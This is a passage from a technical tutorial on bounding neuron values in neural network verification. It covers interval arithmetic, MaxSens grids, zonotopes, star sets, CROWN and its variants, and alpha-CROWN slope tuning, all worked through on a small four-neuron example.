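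This causes the exponential growth that Plate and colleagues measured in their network with ten hidden layers. They call such growth typical of interval arithmetic, because the method ignores how the neurons' states depend on one another. They also tested networks with a clipped ReLU, which never outputs more than a fixed cap. With a cap of 5, the interval bounds stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, since no neuron could pass on more than 5 however wide its own interval was. But a clipped ReLU needs two binary variables instead of one, and mean solving time fell by only 3%, or 7% with a cap of 2.

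Training also affects how loose the intervals are. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues put the interval bounds into the training objective, starting with no perturbation and slowly enlarging the box. On handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, a MILP solver limited to ten minutes per image failed to prove correct and robust classification for 8.05% of test images, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier single network. In 2025, Plate and colleagues found that ordinary training choices also have large effects. Their strongest ℓ₁ penalty shrank the average interval to 0.9% of its unpenalised width. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the intervals about 13 to 15 times wider and solving about five to six times slower. Some of this comes from real differences between the functions the networks compute, rather than from looseness. Still, a verifier that must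 accept any network cannot assume the intervals will be narrow.

### Dividing the input region: MaxSens

Interval bounds get tighter as the input box shrinks, so MaxSens divides the input region into a grid of cells, bounds each cell separately and combines the results. Xiang, Tran and Johnson designed it to enclose a network's possible outputs (*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, 2017). It works with any activation function that never decreases.

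For each cell, the original algorithm runs the network on the cell's centre and then works out how far the neurons can stray from the values they take there. It keeps a single number per layer, the maximum sensitivity, which starts as the radius δ of the cell. At each layer it

- finds the smallest and largest pre-activation of every neuron when each value entering the layer moves by at most δ
- applies the activation function to both, and takes the larger distance from the neuron's output at the centre
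- passes the largest of these distances on to the next layer as the new δ.

Xiang and colleagues state the first of these steps as two optimisation problems per neuron, but the solution is the interval formula with the same radius for every input. This formula also gives the pre-activation bounds that a MILP needs. The bounds over the whole region are the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among the cells.

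Using one radius for a whole layer saves memory but loosens the bounds. Liu and colleagues describe two tighter versions. One gives each neuron its own radius but keeps the interval centred on the neuron's output at the cell's centre. The other is interval arithmetic, which keeps each neuron's smallest and largest outputs without centring the interval. MaxSens is therefore at best as tight as interval arithmetic on a single cell, and any advantage comes from dividing the region into cells.

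The example shows both effects if we treat the whole square as one cell. At its centre, (0, 0), both first-layer neurons output 0, and elsewhere in the cell each can output up to 2. The original algorithm therefore gives a₁ and a₂ the range [−2, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. It gives s the range [−4, 4], whereas plain intervals gave [0, 4].

Suppose we cut the square into four equal cells and use intervals on each. In the cell where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ at most 1, so s is at most 3. In the cell below it, z₁ is at most 1 and z₂ at most 2, so s is again at most 3. In the two cells on the left, where x₁ is never positive, s is at most 1. Over the whole square, s therefore lies in [0, 3], z₃ in [−3, 0] and z₄ in [−2.5, 0.5], which are the tighter bounds from the previous section. With these bounds, neuron 3 is stable and the root bound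 proves the claim without branching. The original algorithm, which uses one radius per layer, gives [−2, 3] for s on the same four cells, with the same upper bound but a worse lower bound.

With cells of width h, the upper bound on s is 2 + h. Sixteen cells of width 0.5 lower this bound to 2.5, so z₄ is at most 0 and neuron 4 is stable as well. The second layer then needs no binary variables.

However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n. A box with sides of length 1 needs ⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ cells of radius δ. This is manageable when n = 2. In 2017, Xiang and colleagues processed 25 cells in 0.044 seconds and 1,600 cells in 0.251 seconds, on a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons. They could not settle a safety question about the same network with 15 cells, and needed 60 to prove the network safe. But for a 28 by 28 image, even splitting each pixel's range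 in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Depth affects running time much less, because the number of cells stays fixed from layer to layer and separate processors can handle separate cells. The overestimate within each cell still grows with each layer, so a deeper network tends to need a finer grid. Liu and colleagues mention a later version by the same group that adapts the grid to the property being checked, and another verifier, ReluVal, that looks for the inputs most worth splitting. Both use fewer cells where a coarse grid is enough.

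### MaxSens in verifiers of neural controllers

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system and chooses the next action. It usually has far fewer inputs than an image classifier. In the benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues use, a pendulum has two state variables, a simple car has four, and a pair of cars, one following the other, has six.

Verifying such a system requires following it through time. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) encloses the nonlinear equations of motion between piecewise-linear bounds, so that the controller and the physical system fit into one MILP. Solving it for the smallest and largest value of each state variable gives a box containing the states the system can reach. The next time step can start from this new box, but the controller's neurons then need new bounds. The car benchmark runs for 50 steps, so the time spent on slow bound computations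 would add up, which favours interval methods.

According to Akinwande and colleagues, OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT, uses the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues but replaces interval arithmetic with MaxSens because MaxSens is tighter. Given what MaxSens computes, it can be tighter only if the verifier divides the box of states into cells. Ten slices per variable would mean 100 cells for the pendulum, 10,000 for the car and a million for the pair of cars, at every time step. Sidrane and colleagues themselves criticise earlier tools for splitting the initial states into cells, because the computation grows so quickly with the number of state variables. OVERTVerify's use of MaxSens is therefore weak evidence that its MILPs had tighter bounds than interval arithmetic would have given. Akinwande and colleagues have since moved to CROWN, which substitutes linear inequalities backwards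 to the input instead of carrying boxes forward.

Sidrane and colleagues also describe a loss of precision between time steps, similar to the loss between layers. Each time a verifier replaces the set of reachable states with a simpler set, it adds states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from this larger set and enlarges it again. Control theorists call this the wrapping effect. OVERT reduces it by encoding several time steps in one MILP, which keeps the relationships between the state variables. The MILP then contains a copy of the controller for each step, and every copy needs neuron bounds.

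### Zonotopes

Instead of cutting the input region into pieces, one can use a shape that records how neurons depend on one another. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₘgₘ,

where each symbol ε can take any value from −1 to 1. The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g are called generators. Neurons whose values contain the same symbol move together, which a box cannot express.

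The affine step is exact. It multiplies the centre and every generator by the weight matrix and adds the biases to the centre. A neuron's bounds are its entry in the centre c, plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. Both have the range [−2, 2], as before, but the expressions also show that the two neurons share their inputs.

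For the ReLU step, a stable neuron keeps its expression if it is on, and its expression becomes 0 if it is off. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the standard relaxation encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin. The vertical distance between them is d = −l·u/(u − l), the largest gap in the triangle. The neuron's output becomes

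a = λz + d/2 + (d/2)·ε′,

where ε′ is a new symbol that covers the strip between the lines. The strip has area −l·u, twice that of the triangle. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of relaxation to a verifier called DeepZ. An earlier zonotope verifier, Ai2, cut the set apart wherever a ReLU switches and then joined the pieces under one new zonotope. Relaxing each ReLU directly proved more efficient.

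For the first layer of the example, λ = 0.5 and d = 1, so

- a₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
- a₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄
- s = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The symbol ε₂, which stands for x₂, has cancelled. The remaining terms can move s by up to 2 either way, so s lies in [−1, 3], z₃ in [−4, 0] and z₄ in [−3.5, 0.5]. Neuron 3 is stable, and y = a₄ is at most 0.5, which proves the claim without a solver.

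The upper bound is still 1 too high because the zonotope treats ε₃ and ε₄ as independent. In the network, ε₃ equals |z₁| − 1 and ε₄ equals |z₂| − 1. On the diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2, so ε₃ + ε₄ never exceeds 0, but the zonotope allows both to be 1.

The lower bound of −1 is worse than the interval bound of 0, and it is too low because a sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative. It comes from the lower line, which is below zero when z is negative. A zonotope is therefore not always tighter than a box. But we can always run both methods and keep the better bound on each side, which here gives s the range [0, 3].

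Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so the amount of computation rises with depth. For an image with 784 pixels and 500 unstable neurons in the earlier layers, the affine step multiplies the weight matrix by 1,285 vectors, compared with two vectors in interval arithmetic. This is still ordinary matrix arithmetic and doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

### Star sets

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its symbols must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The affine step works the same way, is also exact, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. At the ReLU step, the method adds a new symbol for the output of each unstable neuron, along with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. These inequalities let it keep the triangle instead of widening it into a strip, so the output can never be negative.

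Because of the inequalities, adding absolute values no longer gives the bounds. Each neuron instead requires two linear programs, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. These programs grow with depth, since every unstable neuron in the earlier layers adds a variable and three constraints. They have the same constraints as the LP relaxation of those layers, so they give the same bounds as optimising each neuron over that relaxation.

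In the example, the star set gives s the range [0, 3]. It contains the points of the interval box with a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3, so it excludes the corner at (2, 2) but is still larger than the true triangle. The table compares all the results.

| Set | Range of s | Range of z₃ | Range of z₄ | Unstable neurons in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | [0, 2] | [−3, −1] | [−2.5, −0.5] | 0 |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [−3, 1] | [−2.5, 1.5] | 2 |
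| Original MaxSens, one cell | [−4, 4] | [−7, 1] | [−6.5, 1.5] | 2 |
| Original MaxSens, four cells | [−2, 3] | [−5, 0] | [−4.5, 0.5] | 1 |
| Intervals, four cells | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 1 |
| Intervals, sixteen cells | [0, 2.5] | [−3, −0.5] | [−2.5, 0] | 0 |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [−4, 0] | [−3.5, 0.5] | 1 |
| Star set | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 1 |

The zonotope and the star set have the same upper bound on s because they bound each ReLU from above by the same line and both weights in s are positive. With negative weights, the lower edges would matter. For a neuron that received −a₁ − a₂, the zonotope's upper bound would be 1 and the star set's would be 0, the exact maximum. The four cells also happen to give 3 because of their width.

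Star sets can also represent the ReLU exactly by splitting the set at each unstable neuron into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. The first layer of the example then produces four pieces, which match the four cases in the hand proof and together give the exact range [0, 2]. A layer with k unstable neurons can turn one set into 2ᵏ, and each of these can split again in the next layer. Liu and colleagues describe methods that try to limit the time and memory this takes by processing the pieces in parallel or storing them more compactly. Exact splitting is of little use for computing the bounds in a MILP, because it already enumerates the cases that the solver is meant to search.

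Two other kinds of zonotope avoid covering the folded set with a convex one. In a polynomial zonotope, symbols can be multiplied together or raised to powers, so the set can have curved sides and dents. Akinwande and colleagues name CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, as one of the most competitive tools for verifying neural controllers. A hybrid zonotope adds symbols that can take only two values, which lets it represent both branches of a ReLU exactly. Computing a neuron's bounds from a hybrid zonotope is itself a mixed-integer problem.

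## CROWN: bounds from substituting linear inequalities backwards

In the four-neuron network, CROWN gives the same upper bound of 3 on s = a₁ + a₂ as the star set, without solving a linear program. It bounds each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, as a zonotope does. But it then works backwards from the neuron to be bounded, replacing each layer's outputs with linear expressions in the previous layer's outputs until only the network's inputs remain. Maximising the resulting expression over the input box takes one weighted sum.

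Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) to find the largest perturbation size ε for which they could prove that an image keeps its label. They searched for ε by bisection and recomputed every neuron's bounds at each trial value. A MILP has a fixed input box, so it needs these bounds only once.

### Two lines for each ReLU

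Take an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u. CROWN's upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle relaxation,

a ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l),

and its lower line passes through the origin,

a ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

Every such α gives a valid lower line, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The triangle has two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. CROWN uses a single lower line, so its relaxation is looser than the triangle. In return, there is exactly one inequality to substitute on each side, so CROWN doesn't need a solver to find the best combination of inequalities.

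For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU itself.

### Substituting back to the input

Suppose we want an upper bound on one pre-activation in layer k. The pre-activation equals c·a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + d, where c is the neuron's row of the weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and d is its bias. CROWN repeats two steps for each earlier hidden layer v, from k − 1 down to 1.

The first step replaces every output aᵢ with one of its two lines. If the coefficient cᵢ is positive, the expression grows with aᵢ, so an upper bound requires the upper line. If cᵢ is negative, the expression is largest when aᵢ is smallest, so an upper bound requires the lower line. The second step replaces the pre-activations z⁽ᵛ⁾ with W⁽ᵛ⁾a⁽ᵛ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵛ⁾, which is exact, and collects the terms.

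Write mᵢ for the slope of the chosen line and tᵢ for its intercept:

- mᵢ = λᵢ and tᵢ = −λᵢlᵢ if the neuron is unstable and cᵢ ≥ 0
- mᵢ = αᵢ and tᵢ = 0 if the neuron is unstable and cᵢ < 0
- mᵢ = 1 and tᵢ = 0 if the neuron is always on
- mᵢ = 0 and tᵢ = 0 if the neuron is always off.

With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, one round of the two steps gives the new coefficients and constant

c′ = (c ⊙ m) W⁽ᵛ⁾ and d′ = d + c·t + (c ⊙ m)·b⁽ᵛ⁾.

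Multiplying by W⁽ᵛ⁾ can change the signs of the coefficients, so the method must choose the lines again at each layer. After the last round, the pre-activation is at most c·x + d for every allowed input x. The same procedure with the two lines swapped gives a lower bound.

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must already have bounds for all the earlier layers. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on proving such bounds to someone who cannot see the network's weights, describes this as a recursion in which bounding layer k first calls CROWN on layers 1 to k − 1. A program would normally work forwards from the first layer, running a separate backward pass to the input for each new layer.

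### The worst case over the input region

The last step is to maximise c·x + d over the allowed inputs. For a box that extends ε on each side of a centre x₀, the maximum is

c·x₀ + d + ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

which is the interval formula for a first-layer neuron. More generally, Zhang and colleagues allow any x whose distance from x₀, measured in the p-norm, is at most ε. The maximum is then c·x₀ + d + ε‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm, meaning the largest value of c·v over all vectors v whose p-norm is at most 1.

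For a box, p is infinite and q = 1, which gives the sum of absolute values above. For a round ball, p = q = 2. If the limit applies to the total change over all pixels, then p = 1 and q is infinite, and the largest increase comes from changing only the pixel whose coefficient has the largest absolute value.

Interval arithmetic takes a worst case at every layer, so it can treat x₂ as 1 in one term and −1 in another. CROWN combines terms in the same variable, which may cancel, before taking the worst case over the inputs.

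### The four-neuron network

The first-layer bounds are exactly [−2, 2], so λ = 0.5 for both neurons, and the upper lines are a₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. Both have coefficient 1 in s, so

s ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, as they did in the zonotope. Since z₃ = s − 3 and z₄ = s − 2.5, it follows that z₃ ≤ 0 and z₄ ≤ 0.5. Neuron 3 is therefore always off, although interval arithmetic had left it unstable.

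For the lower bound, with the same slope α for both neurons,

s ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 0 gives the exact bound, 0, while a slope of 1 gives −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. With slope 1, the bounds are [−5, 0] for z₃ and [−4.5, 0.5] for z₄.

Even with these loose lower bounds, one more backward pass proves the claim that the output y stays below 1. Neuron 3 contributes nothing, so y = a₄. For neuron 4, λ = 0.5/5 = 0.1, and therefore

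y ≤ 0.1(z₄ + 4.5) = 0.1(a₁ + a₂ + 2) ≤ 0.1(x₁ + 4) ≤ 0.5.

Here CROWN's output bound is tight enough to answer the question without a MILP. When the output bound is too loose, the MILP encoding needs bounds on the hidden neurons, which CROWN has already computed.

### Choosing the lower slope

Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 when u < |l|, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area consists of a triangle of size αl²/2 to the left of zero and one of size (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so either α = 0 or α = 1 minimises it, depending on whether |l| or u is larger.

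When u = |l|, every slope gives the same area, and the published rule picks a slope of 1. Both first-layer neurons in the example meet this condition, and the area is 2 for any slope. The lower bound on s still varies with the slopes, from 0 to −2, and the published rule gives −2, the loosest bound.

The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, regardless of how later layers use the neuron's output. Slope 0 is better in the example because s only adds the two outputs, but slope 1 can be better when a later neuron subtracts a closely related quantity. Suppose the first layer had another neuron with pre-activation z₁ + 2, which is never negative, and a later neuron computed a₁ − (z₁ + 2). Slope 1 gives a lower bound of z₁ − z₁ − 2 = −2, which is exact, while slope 0 gives −z₁ − 2, which can be as low as −4.

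The lower slope also affects upper bounds. In an upper bound on a₁ − a₂, neuron 2 has a negative coefficient, so CROWN uses its lower line, with slope α. This gives 0.5z₁ + 1 − αz₂, whose maximum is 2 when α = 0 and 3 when α = 1. The true maximum is 2. The best slope may therefore differ between neurons and between bounds, so α-CROWN tunes the slopes separately.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, explain how CROWN can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. If we bound each ReLU by horizontal lines, at ReLU(l) below and ReLU(u) above, all the coefficients become zero after one substitution and CROWN reduces to interval arithmetic. For an unstable neuron, these lines are 0 and u. CROWN's upper line is never above u on the interval, so it is at least as tight as the horizontal one. Its lower line is never below 0 if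 α = 0, but any positive slope puts it below 0 wherever z is negative, which can loosen the bounds. Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with slope 0 is always at least as tight as interval arithmetic, a guarantee that the area rule lacks.

Their experiments suggest that neither rule is best for every network. The area rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0 on an ordinarily trained digit classifier, where more than 95% of the neurons were unstable. Slope 0 did better on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with interval bounds. They tested that classifier on 100 images with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and measured how often each method failed to prove that the classification was correct and robust. Interval arithmetic failed on 70.10% of the images. A single backward pass from the output, with interval bounds for the hidden layers, failed on 85.66% with the area rule and 70.01% with slope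 0.

Slope 0 gained so little because most neurons in the second network were always off, and for those neurons interval arithmetic and CROWN use the same lines. The comparison also leaves out full CROWN, which needed more than the graphics card's 12 GB of memory.

### Keeping the better of the two bounds

As with zonotopes, a program can also compute interval bounds, then keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. In the example, intervals give s the range [0, 4] and CROWN with the published tie rule gives [−2, 3], so together they give [0, 3]. The resulting intervals are [−3, 0] for z₃ and [−2.5, 0.5] for z₄, the tighter pair with which the MILP needed no branching.

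The extra computation is negligible because interval arithmetic is fast, but the gain can also be small. On neuron 4, raising the lower bound from −4.5 to −2.5 reduces the largest gap in the triangle relaxation only from 0.45 to 0.42, because the upper bound is much closer to zero. The gain is larger when an interval bound makes a neuron stable and CROWN's does not. For example, if a neuron computed s itself, the interval bound would show that it is never negative, while CROWN's lower bound of −2 would leave it unstable.

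Because the area rule chooses slopes based on the bounds, tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen bounds in a later layer. For example, raising a neuron's lower bound from −3 to −2 when its upper bound is 2 switches the slope from 0 to 1, which may loosen a later bound. Comparing again with the interval bounds at every layer and keeping the tighter ones limits this loosening. A program could also run CROWN once with each slope and keep the tighter bounds, which takes about twice the computation.

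*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a current implementation, Luna, that runs interval arithmetic through the whole network first and then runs CROWN only for the neurons that are still unstable. Skipping stable neurons does not loosen any later bound, because a stable neuron's lines are the same however wide its interval is. While tuning slopes, Luna also keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far for each hidden neuron.

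### Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and symbolic intervals

CROWN is one of several closely related methods from around 2018. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN's direct predecessor, Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin performs the same backward substitution but sets α = λ, so its two lines are parallel. On the larger networks tested, it was 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming, and the ε it could certify was within 35% of theirs, usually about 10%.

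Zhang and colleagues then measured the benefit of the more flexible slope. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified ε rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, an increase of 21%. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers, it rose by 26%. Computation took about twice as long, at 3.57 instead of 1.53 seconds per image on the first network and 16.66 instead of 8.98 on the second. Fast-Lin's parallel lines give a neuron's upper and lower bounds the same coefficients, so it can compute them once for both, while CROWN has to compute two sets.

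Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, classify these methods by the bounding lines they use. Fast-Lin, Neurify and the zonotope verifier DeepZ use parallel lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope of the lower line from l and u.

Fast-Lin, which works backwards, and DeepZ, which works forwards, give the same bounds in exact arithmetic. When DeepZ maximises a zonotope's expression, it sets the symbol introduced for each unstable neuron to 1 if the neuron's coefficient is positive and to −1 if it is negative. This is equivalent to Fast-Lin's choice between the upper and lower lines.

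DeepPoly bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons and then substitutes backwards. Zhao and colleagues treat its bounds as numerically identical to CROWN's, and LeCates and Wu call the two analyses equivalent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no tuning steps and a starting slope of 0 or 1. The bounds are the same only if both implementations also break ties in the same way. Using slope 0 at a tie would also minimise the area, but would give s a lower bound of 0 instead of −2.

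Symbolic interval methods give each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the network's inputs, and propagate these bounds forwards through the layers. ReluVal replaces an unstable neuron's linear expressions with constants wherever they cross zero, so in the example it would give the interval bound s ≤ 4. Neurify uses the parallel lines instead, which keeps the dependence on the inputs.

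Carrying expressions forwards can lose cancellations that a backward pass keeps. Suppose the next layer computes p = a₁ + a₂ and q = a₁, neither of which is ever negative, and a later neuron computes p − q. In a backward pass, a₁ cancels and leaves a₂, which is at most 2. A forward pass with slope 0 stores x₁ + 2 as the upper expression for p and 0 as the lower expression for q, so its upper bound on p − q is x₁ + 2, which can reach 3. A zonotope avoids this loss because it represents a₁ with the same symbols in both p and q.

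Lyu and colleagues call the forward version with two expressions "linear bound propagation". They show that it is equivalent to CROWN if each backward pass stops after one layer and then substitutes the stored expressions. Stopping after more layers gives intermediate methods, which take longer but preserve more cancellations.

The table gives the results of these choices on the example.

| Method | Lower line for an unstable ReLU | Range of s | Range of z₃ | Range of z₄ |
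|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 (upper line is u) | [0, 4] | [−3, 1] | [−2.5, 1.5] |
| Fast-Lin and DeepZ | λz | [−1, 3] | [−4, 0] | [−3.5, 0.5] |
| CROWN, published tie rule | z | [−2, 3] | [−5, 0] | [−4.5, 0.5] |
| CROWN, slope 0 | 0 | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | [−2.5, 0.5] |
| CROWN, published tie rule, combined with intervals | z | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | [−2.5, 0.5] |

All the methods except intervals use the same upper line, so they give s the same upper bound. They also give the same bounds on the first layer, where the bounds are exact, and wherever every earlier neuron is stable. Their bounds differ once the calculation uses an unstable neuron's lower line.

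Salman and colleagues also connect these methods to linear programming. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived an algorithm from the dual of the LP relaxation, a companion problem in which every solution gives a valid bound. Their algorithm performs the same backward computation and reproduces Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the choice of α. CROWN can therefore be seen as a quick way to compute one good dual solution without searching for the best one.

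### Computation and memory

For a network with L layers of n neurons, interval arithmetic takes about Ln² multiplications and CROWN takes about L²n³. To bound all n neurons in a layer, CROWN stacks their coefficients into an n by n matrix and multiplies it by the weight matrix of each earlier layer. Each matrix product takes n³ multiplications, and the backward pass from layer k uses about k products, so the total over all L layers is proportional to L²n³.

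CROWN needs Ln times as many multiplications as interval arithmetic, or roughly 4,000 times as many for four layers of 1,024 neurons. The difference in running time can be much smaller because graphics processors (GPUs) carry out large matrix multiplications in parallel. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per image for CROWN and 0.006 for interval arithmetic on a digit classifier they had trained in the ordinary way, a ratio of about 40.

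CROWN suits GPUs because nearly all its work is matrix multiplication, and choosing the lines takes only a simple formula for each neuron. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, compares CROWN to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training. Both move backwards through the network and multiply by the same weights, and the tutorial says their running times are similar. It also notes that a GPU can process many input regions in one batch, which helps verifiers that split the input box.

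Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A convolutional layer has few distinct weights, but the coefficient matrix between two layers can have an entry for every pair of neurons. A layer with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 image has 32,768 neurons, so a full matrix between two such layers has over a billion entries and takes 4.3 GB at four bytes per entry. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network. On a larger network, they had to use a CPU, which took about half an hour per image.

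Newer hardware and software have moved this limit. In 2026, LeCates and Wu tested two implementations on CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, using a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Both finished all 200 problems, averaging 13 and 25 seconds, even though tuning the slopes required repeating the CROWN computation at each of 20 steps. On 40 processor cores without a GPU, they finished only 170 and 100 of the problems within 300 seconds. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 13,000 parameters, both implementations took more than twice as long on the GPU machine.

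One way to reduce the computation is to use interval bounds for all the hidden layers and run a single backward pass from the output. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this hybrid, CROWN-IBP, for training, which requires recomputing the bounds constantly. It is of limited use for building a MILP. The output bound gets tighter and may rule out some labels, but the hidden neurons keep their interval bounds, so CROWN-IBP removes no more of their binary variables than interval bounds alone.

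### Other activation functions

The backward substitution works for any activation function that we can bound by two lines on an interval. Zhang and colleagues give rules for three S-shaped functions, tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, which bend upwards below zero and downwards above it:

- If l ≥ 0, the lower line joins the two ends of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent to the curve at any point in the interval.
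- If u ≤ 0, the upper line joins the two ends, and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the interval contains zero, the upper line passes through the curve's left end and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero. The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero.

In the last case, a short binary search finds the point of contact. If that point falls outside the interval, the line joining the two ends is valid and replaces the tangent. In 2018, bounding networks with these functions took about 20% longer than bounding ReLU networks of the same size.

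Zhang and colleagues also tried bounding the ReLU by a parabola on one side. The substitution then produces a quadratic function. They chose the curves so that maximising this function stayed a convex problem, then solved it by gradient steps. This sometimes gave tighter bounds on two-layer networks, but it lacks the closed formula that makes CROWN fast.

For a MILP, these extensions matter mainly when the network also has ReLUs or other piecewise-linear parts. A finite set of linear constraints with binary variables cannot represent tanh exactly, but CROWN can still pass valid bounds through a tanh layer to the ReLUs after it.

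### The auto_LiRPA library

auto_LiRPA is the most widely used implementation of these methods. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, a general name for CROWN, DeepPoly and similar methods on networks of any structure. The library represents a network as a graph of operations, each with its own rule for linear bounds. This accommodates skip connections, where one layer's output reaches a later layer by two routes. The backward pass adds up the coefficients from both routes before it goes further, so terms can cancel between them.

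According to LeCates and Wu, auto_LiRPA computes the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. Because auto_LiRPA is written in Python, it is awkward to build into verifiers in other languages, so they wrote Luna in C++. With tuned slopes, Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all eleven benchmarks they tried, and its bounds were about as tight or tighter. Zhao and colleagues used auto_LiRPA with a separate MILP solver, computing interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds on a GPU and passing them to Gurobi.

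Both programs use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their bounds are valid only up to rounding errors, which can change whether a neuron counts as stable. In the example, CROWN's upper bound on z₃ is exactly 0, and rounding it up by even a billionth would give neuron 3 a binary variable that it doesn't need. Rounding it down would be harmless here because the true maximum is −1, but it would make the bound invalid for a neuron that actually reaches it.

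Salman and colleagues note that DeepPoly and DeepZ account for rounding in their calculations. A newer approach checks the result afterwards. *TorchLean* (2026) represents neural networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. An outside verifier can supply a bound and a certificate for Lean to check.

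## Tuning the slopes, and the limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

CROWN sets the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule, and on the four-neuron network the published rule gives the loosest possible lower bound on s = a₁ + a₂. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which treats the slopes as variables and improves them with gradient steps. With the best slopes, its bound matches that of a linear program over the triangle relaxation. No slopes can give a tighter bound than that program while the hidden neurons' bounds stay fixed, so tighter bounds need constraints that link several neurons, or a neuron and its separate inputs.

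### Gradient steps on the slopes

For given slopes α, the backward pass ends in a linear function c(α)·x + d(α) of the network's inputs, and the minimum of this function over the input box is a valid lower bound. α-CROWN looks for the slopes that make this minimum as large as possible:

lower bound = max over α of [ min over x of c(α)·x + d(α) ], with every slope between 0 and 1.

The inner minimum has a closed formula, so the software used to train networks can also compute the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes. α-CROWN repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. The reset keeps the bound valid, because a line of slope 1.2 would lie above the ReLU for positive z, and a line of slope −0.2 would lie above it for negative z.

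In the example, if both first-layer neurons use the same slope α, the lower bound on s is −2α. Its derivative is −2, so with a step size of 0.1, each step lowers α by 0.2. Starting from the published slope of 1, five steps raise the bound from −2 to −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and then 0, which is exact. A sixth step would take α to −0.2, but the reset would return it to 0.

All six of these bounds are valid, so the program can stop whenever it runs out of time. Some LP solvers maximise by moving from one feasible point to a better one. If such a solver stops early, the value it has reached may be lower than the network's true maximum, and so not an upper bound.

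Tuning doesn't change the upper bound of 3 on s. Both outputs have positive coefficients there, so CROWN uses only the upper lines, and the neurons' bounds determine those lines.

Ideally, each bound has its own set of slopes. In a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 unstable neurons each, bounding every hidden neuron above and below would then take 12.6 million slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets all neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the number to 12,288. Sharing can loosen the bounds. Suppose the second layer of the example computed both s and a₁ − (z₁ + 2), the neuron from the previous section that does best with slope 1. With slope α for neuron 1 and slope 0 for neuron 2, the two lower bounds are −2α and 2α − 4. The exact values are 0 and −2, and no single α gives both. Luna keeps the tightest bound that each neuron reaches as the slopes are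 tuned, which can recover part of this loss.

### When tuned slopes match a linear program

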